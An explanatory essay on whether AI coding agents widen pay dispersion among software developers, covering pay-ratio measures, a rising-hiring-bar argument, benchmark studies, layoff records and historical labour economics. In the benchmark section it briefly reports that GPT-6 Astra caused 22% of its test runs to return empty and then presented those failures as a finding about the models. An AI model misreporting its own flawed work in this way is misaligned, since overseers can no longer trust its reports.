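# Whether AI widens pay gaps among software engineers, and what a winner-take-most labour market would look like

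## How pay gaps among developers are measured and what can change them

Software developers with the same job title can earn very different amounts, and AI systems now write much of the code that they used to write by hand. Economists and developers disagree about how this will affect pay gaps. AI might bring weak developers closer to strong ones, because it gives everyone the same competent help. It might also multiply what strong developers can produce and leave employers with little reason to hire anyone else. The developer Florian Herrengt expects roughly this second outcome in *AI is removing the middle class of software engineering* (2026).

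There is evidence that AI can narrow gaps between workers and that it can widen them, some of it from outside software. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes a call centre where an AI assistant raised support staff's productivity by 15% overall. Novices and less skilled staff resolved 30% more issues per hour, while highly skilled staff gained nothing and the quality of their answers fell slightly. In Kenya, however, researchers gave an AI assistant to entrepreneurs, and the less skilled ones had lower revenues and profits than those who worked without it. They tended to act on generic advice that did not suit their businesses, while stronger entrepreneurs picked out the suggestions that did. A plausible reading is that AI narrows gaps in work where people can use its answers largely unchanged and widens them where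 people must judge the answers first, and programming involves plenty of both.

Some of the disagreement is also about which pay gap to measure. The term has several meanings, and one gap can change while the others stay the same.

### Ratios and shares

Pay dispersion is how widely earnings vary within a group, which here is mostly people in the same occupation. The usual measures compare pay at different percentiles. A tenth of the group earns less than the 10th percentile, half earns less than the median, and a tenth earns more than the 90th percentile. The 90/50 ratio is pay at the 90th percentile divided by median pay, and the 90/10 ratio is pay at the 90th percentile divided by pay at the 10th. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, publishes both ratios for full-time employees in its *Gross earnings* dataset.

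The inequality database WID.world defines the top 1% share as the combined income of the best-paid 1% divided by the income of the whole group.

A made-up list of 100 developers shows all three at work:

| Number of developers | Salary of each | Combined pay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $60,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 25 | $90,000 | $2,250,000 |
| 20 | $120,000 | $2,400,000 |
| 20 | $160,000 | $3,200,000 |
| 14 | $240,000 | $3,360,000 |
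| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The 10th person in line earns $60,000, the 50th earns $120,000 and the 90th earns $240,000. The 90/50 ratio is 240,000 / 120,000 = 2, and the 90/10 ratio is 240,000 / 60,000 = 4. The top earner gets $1 million of the group's $13.41 million, so the top 1% share is about 7.5%. The top 1% of all American earners received 7.3% of wages in 1979 and 14.6% in 2021, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank.

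Now suppose everyone on the list gets a 10% raise. Pay at the 90th percentile rises from $240,000 to $264,000, and pay at the 10th rises from $60,000 to $66,000. The gap between them grows from $180,000 to $198,000, but the 90/10 ratio is still 4. A gap measured in dollars will widen in almost any occupation where pay is rising, even if it is rising only because of inflation. Economists mostly prefer measures with scale invariance, which means that multiplying everybody's pay by the same number leaves measured inequality unchanged. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* favors relative distances largely for this reason.

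The three measures also respond to different changes in pay. If the top earner's pay doubles to $2 million, the top 1% share rises to 13.9%, but neither ratio moves because the person at the 90th percentile earns the same as before. If instead the twenty developers on $120,000 drop to $100,000, the 90/50 ratio rises to 2.4 and the 90/10 ratio stays at 4. The 90/50 ratio is therefore the one to use when testing whether the middle is falling behind, and the top 1% share when testing whether pay is becoming concentrated among a few stars.

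### What counts as pay

For developers, which kinds of pay are counted matters nearly as much as which ratio is used. Total compensation is salary plus bonus plus the yearly value of company shares granted. If two developers each have a salary of $180,000, and one also gets a $20,000 bonus and $800,000 in shares spread over four years, that developer's total compensation is $400,000 a year. This is more than twice the other's, but a survey of salaries alone would show no gap between them.

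The main official source on American pay by occupation is a rolling US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey of employers at about 1.1 million workplaces. The BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note* says the survey counts commissions and production bonuses as wages but excludes other bonuses. *Occupation earnings*, by the labour-data company Lightcast, lists stock bonuses and year-end bonuses among the exclusions. These bonuses are the parts of pay most likely to separate a developer at a rich technology company from one at a regional insurer. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, and so most freelancers.

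The survey is also slow to register changes in pay, because each estimate pools six rounds of answers collected over three years. The BLS handbook entry *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* warns that sudden changes in staffing or wages show up only gradually. The estimates for May 2025 include answers from as far back as November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. BLS adjusts the older wages to the later date, but this adjustment cannot recover a change in the spread of pay that happened after employers answered.

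In *Pay gaps within occupations*, Poleg uses Census data to calculate 90/10 pay ratios for selected professions and finds that pay gaps have widened within several of them. Poleg treats the measured gaps as a minimum because the Census caps the highest recorded wages and leaves out shares that an employee has yet to receive.

### Four gaps that look like one

A 90/10 ratio for developers mixes together at least four kinds of difference, and AI could plausibly push them in different directions.

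The dispute centres on the pay gap between developers of different skill. Ideally, researchers would measure it by comparing two people with the same experience and the same job at the same firm, one of whom is better at the work. No pay survey records skill in that sense, so researchers have to infer it from test tasks, past output or someone's rating.

Seniority is the usual proxy for skill, but not a very good one. Senior developers are more skilled on average, but they also earn more because they manage people, know the firm's systems and have had years of raises. BLS counts supervisors who spend at least a fifth of their time on work similar to their team's in the same occupation as the team, so a team leader and a new graduate can be grouped together. A rising pay ratio might mean only that leaders' pay has gone up. A firm that stops hiring graduates also changes its mix of junior and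 senior staff without changing what it pays for skill.

Specialism can also affect pay. Engineers who build AI systems may earn more than engineers who build payroll software because many companies want to hire the same few people at once. That gap would reflect demand for AI products, and it offers little evidence of what happens to a payroll engineer who starts using AI to write code. Headlines about AI and developer pay tend to confuse the two effects.

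Finally, pay gaps reflect the employer premium, the extra pay a person gets for working at one firm rather than another with the same skill and role. According to a summary on the developer blog Adventures in Nodeland, Gergely Orosz, who writes about the software industry, describes three pay markets. Big technology companies and the most successful start-ups pay the most, followed by companies that compete for talent internationally, and then by companies that compete only with local employers. If share prices at the biggest companies double, total compensation there will rise and pay gaps among developers as a whole will widen, even if nobody's skill or tools have changed.

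Poleg's ratios, like most published ones, cannot be used to tell these apart because they do not separate experience, location or specialism. A rise in them is therefore only a reason to look further.

### People who drop out of the figures

Pay statistics exclude people who are out of work, so laying off the lowest-paid developers can make the group look better paid and more equal. Suppose the employer of the 100 developers dismisses the twenty who earn $60,000 and leaves everyone else's pay unchanged. Average pay rises from $134,100 to about $152,600. The 10th percentile among the remaining eighty is now $90,000, so the 90/10 ratio falls from 4 to about 2.7.

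Economists call this a composition effect. Conversable Economist's *The bad news about the big jump in average hourly wages* (2020) gives an example from April 2020, when average hourly earnings in the American private sector rose by $1.34 to $30.01, after a gain of 15 cents in March. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed the increase to the disproportionate number of lower-paid workers who had left the payrolls. Hours worked across the private sector were 14.9% lower than a year earlier.

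If AI shuts weaker developers out of the occupation, measures of pay dispersion may stay flat or even fall. This can happen without layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring, because firms that fire people lose knowledge they need. A graduate whom no firm hires leaves even less trace in pay records than a developer who loses a job. Pay ratios therefore need employment figures beside them, preferably broken down by age and experience. A rise in the 90/10 ratio can also mislead, since a wave of junior hires would raise it by lowering pay at the 10th percentile, and that would hardly be evidence that developers were being shut out.

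### Assistants and agents

A coding assistant suggests code while a person writes. It completes a line or function in the editor, or answers questions in a chat window, and the person decides at each step what to keep. The original GitHub Copilot is the best-known example.

A coding agent carries out whole tasks. The developer describes the desired result, and the agent edits the code and returns a complete change for the developer to check. This is often a pull request, the standard way to propose a change to a shared project. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex came into practical use in the first half of 2025, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 129,134 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub.

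Much of the older research on AI and programmers concerns assistants, so where it suggests that AI narrows gaps between developers, the finding may not carry over to agents. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from about 700 firms to compare software firms that adopted these tools at different times. The estimated increase in lines of code was 12% for assistants, which was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and 30% for agents. Finished software did not increase as much as code did. For agents, the data rule out a rise in completed work of more than 12%, and code review took longer.

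Coding agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Rojas (2026) reports these figures in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, drawing on GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's annual report on site activity. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher. Pull requests drafted by agents still go through the same review as any others.

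Surveys differ on how many developers use agents every day. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) puts daily use at 68% of professional developers between May and July, and at least weekly use at 90%. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) puts daily use at 40% of developers in April. Different samples probably explain part of the difference, and adoption was changing fast enough for the few months between the surveys to matter.

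In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found continued exponential progress, though models were weaker on tasks that need judgement than on coding (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI ability and judged none of the results useful. The ability to decide what to build and to spot a bad change will keep its value if models remain weak at judgement, but if they improve, fewer human skills will separate one developer from another.

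### Three ways technology can move pay apart or together

Technology can increase demand for highly skilled workers relative to less skilled ones, which leads employers to bid up their pay. Economists call this skill-biased technical change. Technology can also change what a job requires. Automating the easy tasks leaves work that fewer people can do, while automating the hard ones opens the job to more people. Finally, technology can create a superstar effect, in which a slightly better performer or programmer can serve a whole market and collect much of its revenue.

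Decades of pay records show how computerisation affected American office workers between the 1960s and the 2010s, and how the arrival of television affected entertainers. The evidence on developers is much more recent. It comes from experiments with AI coding tools, hiring and pay data since 2022, and the two groups in which extreme earnings are easiest to find: researchers at the leading AI labs, and programmers who publish open-source software or sell their work freelance.

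## The argument that the best available model sets the hiring bar

Herrengt's essay, published on 11 August 2026, is mostly about code review. A senior developer arrives on a Monday to find seven pull requests waiting, the first of which adds 24,506 lines and removes 3,938. A colleague who finished a feature the week before cannot explain where its data comes from. They ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and neither can tell whether the answer is true. Herrengt draws a prediction about salaries from scenes like this.

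The argument starts with what employers pay for. Agents have made code cheap, so a developer who can only turn a specification into working code has little left that employers will pay for. Herrengt thinks employers never paid high salaries for that skill. Companies in London and San Francisco could already get code written cheaply elsewhere, yet they kept paying six-figure salaries, presumably for people who make good decisions and keep systems from becoming too complicated. This inference is a little hasty, since firms may also pay extra for colleagues in the same office and time zone. But official American statistics support it. They have long counted programmers, who mostly write code to other people's specifications, separately from software engineers, who have more say in what gets built. Narayanan and Kapoor note that programming has been shrinking as an occupation and pays much less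 than software engineering.

If anyone can get competent code cheaply by typing a request, an employer has no reason to pay a person who adds nothing to it. A developer therefore has to be better than the best current model to be employable, and the bar rises whenever a better model comes out. Skill at prompting does not help much. Barker, in *The vibe coder's career path is doomed*, quotes an earlier essay in which Herrengt saw no "lucrative middle ground" for people whose main talent is getting good work out of AI.

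Strong developers gain because they can give routine work to agents and need fewer colleagues. Weak developers become a bigger risk. They used to make bad decisions slowly enough for somebody to step in, but an agent can add a set of unnecessary database tables in ten minutes. Once customers' data is in those tables, removing them takes a migration plan, a fallback in case the migration fails, and care not to interrupt the service, all while more changes arrive.

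Herrengt concludes that people who cannot judge an AI's output will become much cheaper to hire or lose their jobs, while the money goes to a shrinking group whom employers trust. The essay presents this as a guess ("My bet is that AI pushes salaries further apart") and contains no pay data or estimate of how many developers fall below the bar. Herrengt also writes that bad engineers have become much more expensive to hire. This is consistent with lower pay for them if the expense is the damage they cause, because an employer who expects a developer to cause $50,000 of repairs will offer $50,000 less or make no offer.

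The essay's title is about a disappearing middle class, but its text mostly divides developers into good and bad. Phoenix (2026), in *A Bad Hire Now Ships 100,000 Lines Before You Notice*, explains why the middle in particular might be in trouble. Firms hire juniors for what they may become and pay senior people for judgement. They hired the developers in between for quick, competent implementation, so they rarely examined those developers' judgement. Now they are judging them on it after hiring them. If Phoenix is right, the 90/50 pay ratio should rise even if the 90/10 ratio does not.

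### Five developers and three pay rules

Whether pay gaps widen depends on how employers set salaries based on developers' skill and the available AI, and the essay doesn't specify how they do this. Suppose five developers are paid exactly what their work is worth without AI: $60,000, $80,000, $100,000, $120,000 and $140,000 a year. The top earner makes about 2.33 times as much as the bottom one. Then a model appears that can do work worth $70,000 a year by itself, at almost no cost. A later version can do work worth $90,000.

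Under Rule A, the model raises anyone who uses it to at least its own level, so pay is the larger of the developer's own skill and the model's. Under Rule B, employers pay only for skill above the model's, but AI doubles the value of that extra skill, so pay is twice the difference between the developer's skill and the model's. Under Rule C, AI doubles what everybody can do, so pay doubles too.

| Skill without AI | Rule A, model at 70 | Rule A, model at 90 | Rule B, model at 70 | Rule B, model at 90 | Rule C |
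|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 90 | no job | no job | 120 |
| 80 | 80 | 90 | 20 | no job | 160 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 200 |
| 120 | 120 | 120 | 100 | 60 | 240 |
| 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 100 | 280 |
| Top pay divided by bottom pay | 2.0 | 1.56 | 7 | 5 | 2.33 |

Rule A narrows the gap, and a better model narrows it further. Rule C leaves the ratio unchanged, although the dollar gap doubles from $80,000 to $160,000.

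Rule B is the closest to Herrengt's argument. For the developer worth 60, the formula gives minus 20, which fits the claim that weak developers now cost more than they bring in. That developer loses their job, and the ratio among the other four jumps to 7. When the model improves to 90, the group is worse off, because a second developer loses their job and combined pay drops from $320,000 to $180,000. Yet the ratio falls to 5, only because the worst-paid person has left the data.

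The ratio would swing widely if the model improved in small steps. With the model at 79, the developer worth 80 would earn $2,000 a year and the top earner $122,000, a ratio of 61. With the model at 80, the developer worth 80 drops out and the ratio falls to 3. A ratio of 61 would never appear in real pay records, because nobody would stay for $2,000 a year. If all five developers could earn $50,000 in another occupation and would leave for it, only three would remain with the model at 70. They would earn $60,000, $100,000 and $140,000, a ratio of 2.33, the same as before AI. With the model at 90, only two would remain and the ratio would be 1.67, so someone who looked only at pay ratios would conclude that AI had made the occupation more equal.

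The top earner's share of all pay is a better guide here. Under Rule B without the outside jobs, it rises from 28% before AI to 44% with the model at 70 and 56% with the model at 90. But the best developer's pay falls from $140,000 to $100,000 as the model improves, because their advantage over it shrinks. Herrengt expects the best people to become more valuable. For that to happen, AI has to multiply their advantage over the model faster than improvements in the model reduce it. In the example, the multiplier would have to rise from 2 to more than 2.8 to bring the top developer's pay above $140,000. Once the model reaches 140, nobody has a job, whatever the multiplier.

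Rule A has a weakness too. It describes what people can produce with AI reasonably well, but it is less convincing about what they will earn. If the developer worth 60 only passes on work that the model does for almost nothing, an employer has little obvious reason to pay $70,000 for it. The employer might do so if somebody has to take responsibility for the result, or if few people know how to use the tools, but neither condition looks very secure. In fuller economic models, such as David Autor and Neil Thompson's, the effect on pay depends on whether machines take over the easy or the hard tasks in a job.

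### What weak developers do with good tools

Some developers think Herrengt has the effect on weak colleagues backwards. In their experience, an agent writes tidier code than a weak developer would and tests it more thoroughly. Senior people decide on the design anyway, so the weak developer can do less damage than before.

Others reply that this is true only of routine additions, where an agent can copy a pattern that already exists in the project. When a task does not fit the pattern, the agent tends to write code that works but sits in the wrong place or wastes resources, for example by opening a new network connection for every request. A good developer notices the problem and tells the agent to fix it, while a weak one misses it.

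Phoenix makes sense of both experiences by distinguishing mistakes in implementation from mistakes in architecture. Implementation mistakes have become much easier to fix, because a developer can delete a faulty function, tighten the instructions and generate it again. Architectural mistakes, such as a badly chosen data model, have become harder to fix, because the work of reversing them grows with the amount of code built on top. A senior developer who once had three weeks to notice such a mistake may now have a few days. If this is right, AI narrows the gap between weak and strong developers in the code they write each day but widens it in the few decisions that are hard to undo.

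There is some evidence for the damage, but it does not quite settle who causes it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a collection of sessions between open-source developers and their coding agents. Only 44% of the agents' code survived into the developers' saved changes. Changes that came from "vibe coding", where the person neither supervises the agent nor reviews its code, introduced security holes at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone. The developers had volunteered for the study, so the figures may not be typical. They also compare ways of working rather than levels of skill, and even a very good developer can skip the review when in a hurry.

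Firms can also limit the damage. Herrengt says the reviewer in the story should have refused such a large change, and the change's author should have stopped the agent and broken the work into smaller pieces. A company could require both. It could also give the agents written coding standards to follow, as some teams already do. How much harm a weak developer does would then depend a good deal on the employer.

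Phoenix doubts that this protects the weak developer's salary. An employer can let a new hire make the structural decisions and risk inheriting 60,000 lines of code built on a bad one. Or the employer can write instructions precise enough to rule out bad decisions, but then the new hire is only running the agent, which the employer could do too. Either way, it often makes more financial sense not to hire.

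But Phoenix also thinks that firms following this logic will eventually run out of senior developers. People learn judgement by making structural decisions, living with them and having to reverse them, and they need a job to do that. A firm that refuses to hire developers in the middle is relying on other firms to train its future seniors, which stops working when enough firms do the same. This is an objection to the hiring policy more than to the prediction about pay. A shortage of seniors would presumably push their pay up, so the gap that Herrengt predicts could widen before firms had a reason to change course.

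### Employers who need only adequate software

Much software does not need an outstanding developer. A great deal of commercial programming consists of forms and pages that read and write records in a database, and customers care whether it works. Narayanan and Kapoor say most software engineers work for companies outside the software industry. A wholesaler that needs a stock-keeping system might gain almost nothing from employing the developer worth 140 instead of the one worth 100. Adventures in Nodeland, the blog that summarised Orosz's three pay markets, likewise predicts that AI will sort employers into three tiers with different needs.

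Herrengt would answer that bad software looks adequate at first. It runs, an untrained person sees nothing wrong, and the trouble starts when users report a bug that the team has already tried to fix three times. That seems right for a system that has to last ten years and hold customers' data, but it matters much less for an internal tool that the company will soon throw away.

The objection is a good argument against the idea that strong developers will pull away everywhere, since an employer who needs only adequate software will not bid for them. It is less reassuring for developers near the bar, because the model, with one person overseeing it, may be enough for an employer with modest needs. Pay could then stay fairly even inside such companies while the gap widened between them and the companies that compete for the best people. In the example, Rule B would hold at some employers and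 something closer to Rule A at others.

### How high the bar stands

The model that ranks first overall may not be the best at software engineering, so test results do not support the single level of ability that "the best model" implies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, gave models 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall, but they still called it bad at software engineering.

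An employer can avoid some of this by using one model for mathematics and another for code. The bar for each kind of task is then the best score any available model gets on it, and a developer has to beat that bar on at least one task that matters to the employer. This requirement is milder than the one in the essay, because the five-developer example treats skill as a single number, so a person below the model is below it at everything. A real developer can be worse than the model at most tasks and still be worth hiring for one they do better.

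People still seem to have the advantage on open-ended tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would a colleague's work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but their work on every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

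*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard for employees. Even the two at the top of Epoch's index fell short, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring a hiring bar from benchmark scores.

A second kind of test measures judgement, the skill that is supposed to keep strong developers ahead. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose and interpret experiments in AI research, using eight problems such as selecting data to train a model on. The model being tested decided which experiments to run, while a fixed coding agent wrote all the code so that programming skill would not affect the result. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, who used the same coding agent but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The models and experts each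 had up to 40 hours of computing time on a single high-end chip.

The score was based on how much computing time a model needed to match the best expert attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was roughly 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is like reaching in about 17 hours a result that took the expert 40. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. Recent progress has mostly meant reaching good results sooner, since the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and the quality of their final results only about every fifteen.

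This counts against the view that judgement is safe from AI, because designing a good experiment takes judgement, though of a narrow kind. The problems were already chosen, and every attempt got a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Models were also worse than experts at telling whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in the 540 model submissions they classified, but they found none in the experts' submissions either.

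Work for paying clients is a harder test. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web apps, and human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Most of the projects are not programming, so these results are better evidence about complete, client-ready work in general than about developers.

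All of these tests compare an AI working alone with a standard set by people working largely without it, but an employer who is hiring chooses between the AI alone and the AI with a particular person in charge of it. Someone who codes worse than the model may still be worth a salary for noticing that 22% of the runs came back empty, while a slightly better coder may add very little if the model's code was already good enough. A direct test of Herrengt's bar would measure how much each developer adds to the best available model and check whether those who add more are paid more.

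For the best available model to set the bar for pay, firms would also have to adjust quickly. Fable 5.1 was two points behind GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index, but by 11 November 2026 its successor, Fable 5.2, had set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Most firms review salaries about once a year and cannot adjust developers' pay with each release. If the bar does affect pay, it probably does so after a delay, and mainly through decisions about whom to hire next.

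### Why better models have not led to mass layoffs

If models have been passing one level of ability after another, we might expect a hiring bar like the one Herrengt describes to cause waves of layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the record to June 2026 is enough to reject the idea that mass layoffs begin once AI reaches a certain level of capability. When the payments company Block announced 4,000 job cuts, its founder credited AI, but later reporting described a firm under heavy financial pressure after more than tripling its staff during the pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar discrepancy in every story they examined about AI-driven layoffs of software engineers.

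They also point to New York State, which in March 2025 added an AI checkbox to the form that companies must file before a mass layoff. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, one company had ticked it. This was the coffee company Nespresso, whose 46 affected workers were about 0.2% of the roughly 25,000 covered by the filings. Companies decide whether to tick the box, so the count may be too low. But they do not seem reluctant to cite AI in public. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers said they play up AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because people react better to it than to financial problems.

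Narayanan and Kapoor argue that software work has three layers: deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering it, which includes checking the result and answering for it. AI has compressed execution, which they say was never most of the job. Developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. In a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. Making execution instant and perfect would therefore change less than people expect. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who is still needed despite lifting nothing by hand.

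This is a strong argument against sudden mass unemployment among developers but a weaker one against wider pay gaps, and on some points the two essays agree. Narayanan and Kapoor think that once AI can take over a decision, making it well stops being an advantage, and human judgement becomes valuable for harder decisions instead. That is very close to a rising bar. They are more hopeful about how much work there will be above it, because software keeps getting more complex, but that doesn't settle how many of today's developers can move up. They expect AI to have big effects on which engineers gain and which lose, depending on their seniority, location, kind of firm and how quickly they adapt.

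They also answer the claim that strong developers will need fewer people around them. When software gets cheaper to make, customers buy much more of it, so total demand for developers can grow even as each project needs fewer. If agents let two developers do the work of five, jobs disappear only if firms order less than two and a half times as much software as before. Nobody knows yet whether demand will grow that much, although the amount of software has grown enormously each time it became easier to write.

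Firms can apply a higher hiring bar without laying anyone off. If they adjust mainly by hiring more slowly, they can hold only applicants to the higher standard, which hurts people looking for a first job or trying to change employers.

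## Computers and office workers, 1963 to 2018

Economists have argued for decades about whether computers widened pay gaps, and much of the argument has been about the college wage premium, the extra pay that college graduates get over people who stopped after high school. Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, tracked the premium using 25 annual surveys covering about 1.4 million American workers. Graduates' weekly pay rose about 9% relative to high-school graduates' pay between 1963 and 1971, then fell about 11% by 1979 and rose about 12% by 1987. The swings were larger among people in their first five years of work, with college graduates earning 1.61 times as much as high-school graduates in 1969, 1.44 times in 1979 and 1.82 times in 1987.

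The fall in the 1970s is awkward for anyone who thinks that technology alone sets the premium, since computers did not get worse in that decade. Katz and Murphy's answer was to bring in the number of graduates as well. Their equation is:

log(w₁/w₂) = (1/σ) × [D − log(x₁/x₂)]

On the left, w₁/w₂ is college workers' pay divided by high-school workers' pay. On the right, x₁/x₂ is the amount of college labour divided by the amount of high-school labour. People in between count partly as each, so someone with a year or two of college is 0.69 of a high-school worker and 0.29 of a graduate. D is employers' relative demand for college labour. The last term, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can swap one kind of worker for the other. If σ is 1.41, a 1% rise in graduates' relative pay makes employers use about 1.41% less college labour relative to high-school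 labour. When σ is large, employers switch readily, so relative pay moves little.

Nobody can observe D directly. Katz and Murphy assumed that it grew at a constant rate and estimated:

log(w₁/w₂) = −0.709 × log(x₁/x₂) + 0.033 × years + a constant

The 0.709 is 1/σ, so σ is about 1.41. Over the whole period, the supply of college labour grew by about 4.5% a year relative to high-school labour. This lowered the pay ratio by about 3.2% a year (4.5% × 0.709), while growing demand raised it by 3.3%, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. If relative supply had grown by only 2.5% a year, it would have offset only about 1.8 points of the increase from demand, and the ratio would have risen by about 1.5% a year. At that rate, a pay ratio of 1.5 would have reached about 1.75 after ten years.

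The premium's actual swings broadly follow this pattern. The supply of graduates grew unusually fast in the 1970s, when the premium fell, and more slowly before and after. The equation accounts for 52% of the variation, but fits badly around 1980.

Katz and Murphy were somewhat sceptical of their own estimate, because it relied on 25 yearly observations, each closely related to the one before. They showed that other values of σ would also fit the data if demand had a different history. If σ were 4, for example, demand growth must have slowed sharply in the 1970s and sped up in the 1980s. We cannot tell which history is right from pay and employment figures alone.

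The equation also contains no measure of technology. Katz and Murphy thought that skill-biased technical change probably caused much of the growth in demand for graduates, because most of that growth happened within narrowly defined industries and occupations. Movement of jobs between industries and occupations explained only about a third of it, and foreign trade had small effects. Their inference is reasonable, but D includes everything that raised demand for graduates.

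A more basic limitation is that most developers are graduates, so the college premium is mainly a gap between them and other people. Katz and Murphy found that sex, education and experience accounted for only about a third of the differences in American wages. Inequality among people who were alike in all three also grew, but at different times from the college premium, so Katz and Murphy concluded that the two were distinct phenomena.

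### Pencils and the 1990s

Comparing people who use a computer at work with people who don't is a more direct way to look for the effect of computers. DiNardo and Pischke (1997) did this with German data and found that computer users earned more, but so did people who used pencils. Almost anyone can use a pencil, so that skill probably didn't explain the higher pay. Pencil users tended to have desk jobs, which paid better for other reasons, and the same could be true of computer users. Spitz-Oener writes in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* that research on the question effectively stopped after that. The paper reopened the question with a later round of the same survey.

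The pencil result barely weakens Katz and Murphy's conclusions, because they never compared computer users with non-users. But research on AI could run into the same problem. If developers who use coding agents turn out to earn more than those who don't, the reason may be that richer firms pay higher salaries and also buy agents sooner.

Card and DiNardo (2002) raised a different objection, that American wage inequality stabilised in the 1990s even though computers went on improving. Skill-biased change also does not easily explain why the pay gap between men and women narrowed. Katz and Murphy had a partial answer, since they had found employment shifting toward industries and occupations that employed many women.

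Goldin and Katz (2012) argue in *Long Run Changes in US Wage Structure* that technology has been raising demand for educated workers for at least a century, and that pay gaps still narrowed for most of the twentieth century because the supply of skills grew faster than demand. Inequality in any one decade is therefore a poor guide to how technology is affecting demand for skills. This seems right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because some combination of supply and unobserved demand can explain almost any path of wages.

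### Two clerks

A theory with only two kinds of worker is also too coarse to explain what happened inside offices. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) looked at tasks instead. Computers could take over routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, such as recording a transaction or adding up a column, but not tasks whose rules nobody could write down. In models of this kind, workers lose out when machines take over their tasks, although higher productivity in the rest of the job may offset some of the loss.

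Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), used an AI model to classify the tasks in official American job descriptions. About 50% of the tasks listed in 1977 were routine, compared with 32% in 2018, and routine tasks made up 66% of those that disappeared between those years. Employment fell in occupations with a lot of routine work, as the theory predicts, but pay in those occupations often held up or rose, which is harder to explain.

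Two kinds of clerk show the problem. Both did plenty of routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks: workers | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks: hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock and inventory clerks: workers | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Stock and inventory clerks: hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

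In 1980 the stock clerks earned about 9% more than the bookkeepers, but by 2018 the bookkeepers earned about 46% more than the stock clerks.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers left for people to do. Accounting software took over arithmetic, filing and basic record-keeping. The clerks still had to work out why two sets of accounts disagreed, which takes training, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did could command higher pay. In the stockroom, scanners and inventory systems took over the hard part, which was calculating prices and tracking goods. Counting, weighing and shelving remained, and many more people could do those.

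### A model with a rising bar

Autor and Thompson turn this into a mathematical model. Tasks that need some expertise are ranked from 0 to 1 by difficulty, and each worker has a level of expertise, e, on the same scale. A worker can do task t only if e is at least t, so someone at 0.7 can do everything that someone at 0.3 can do, and harder tasks too. In the model, every job also includes generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that anyone can do and machines never take over.

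Each job is a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do every task that machines don't do. A worker who can do all but one of these produces nothing. This assumption is extreme but partly reasonable, because the parts of a job are often hard to separate. Autor and Thompson give the example of expense claims, which professionals file themselves because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for.

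Machines do every task between 0 and I, the current level of automation. A worker's effective expertise is then the larger of e and I, and the worker can hold any job whose hardest task is at or below that level.

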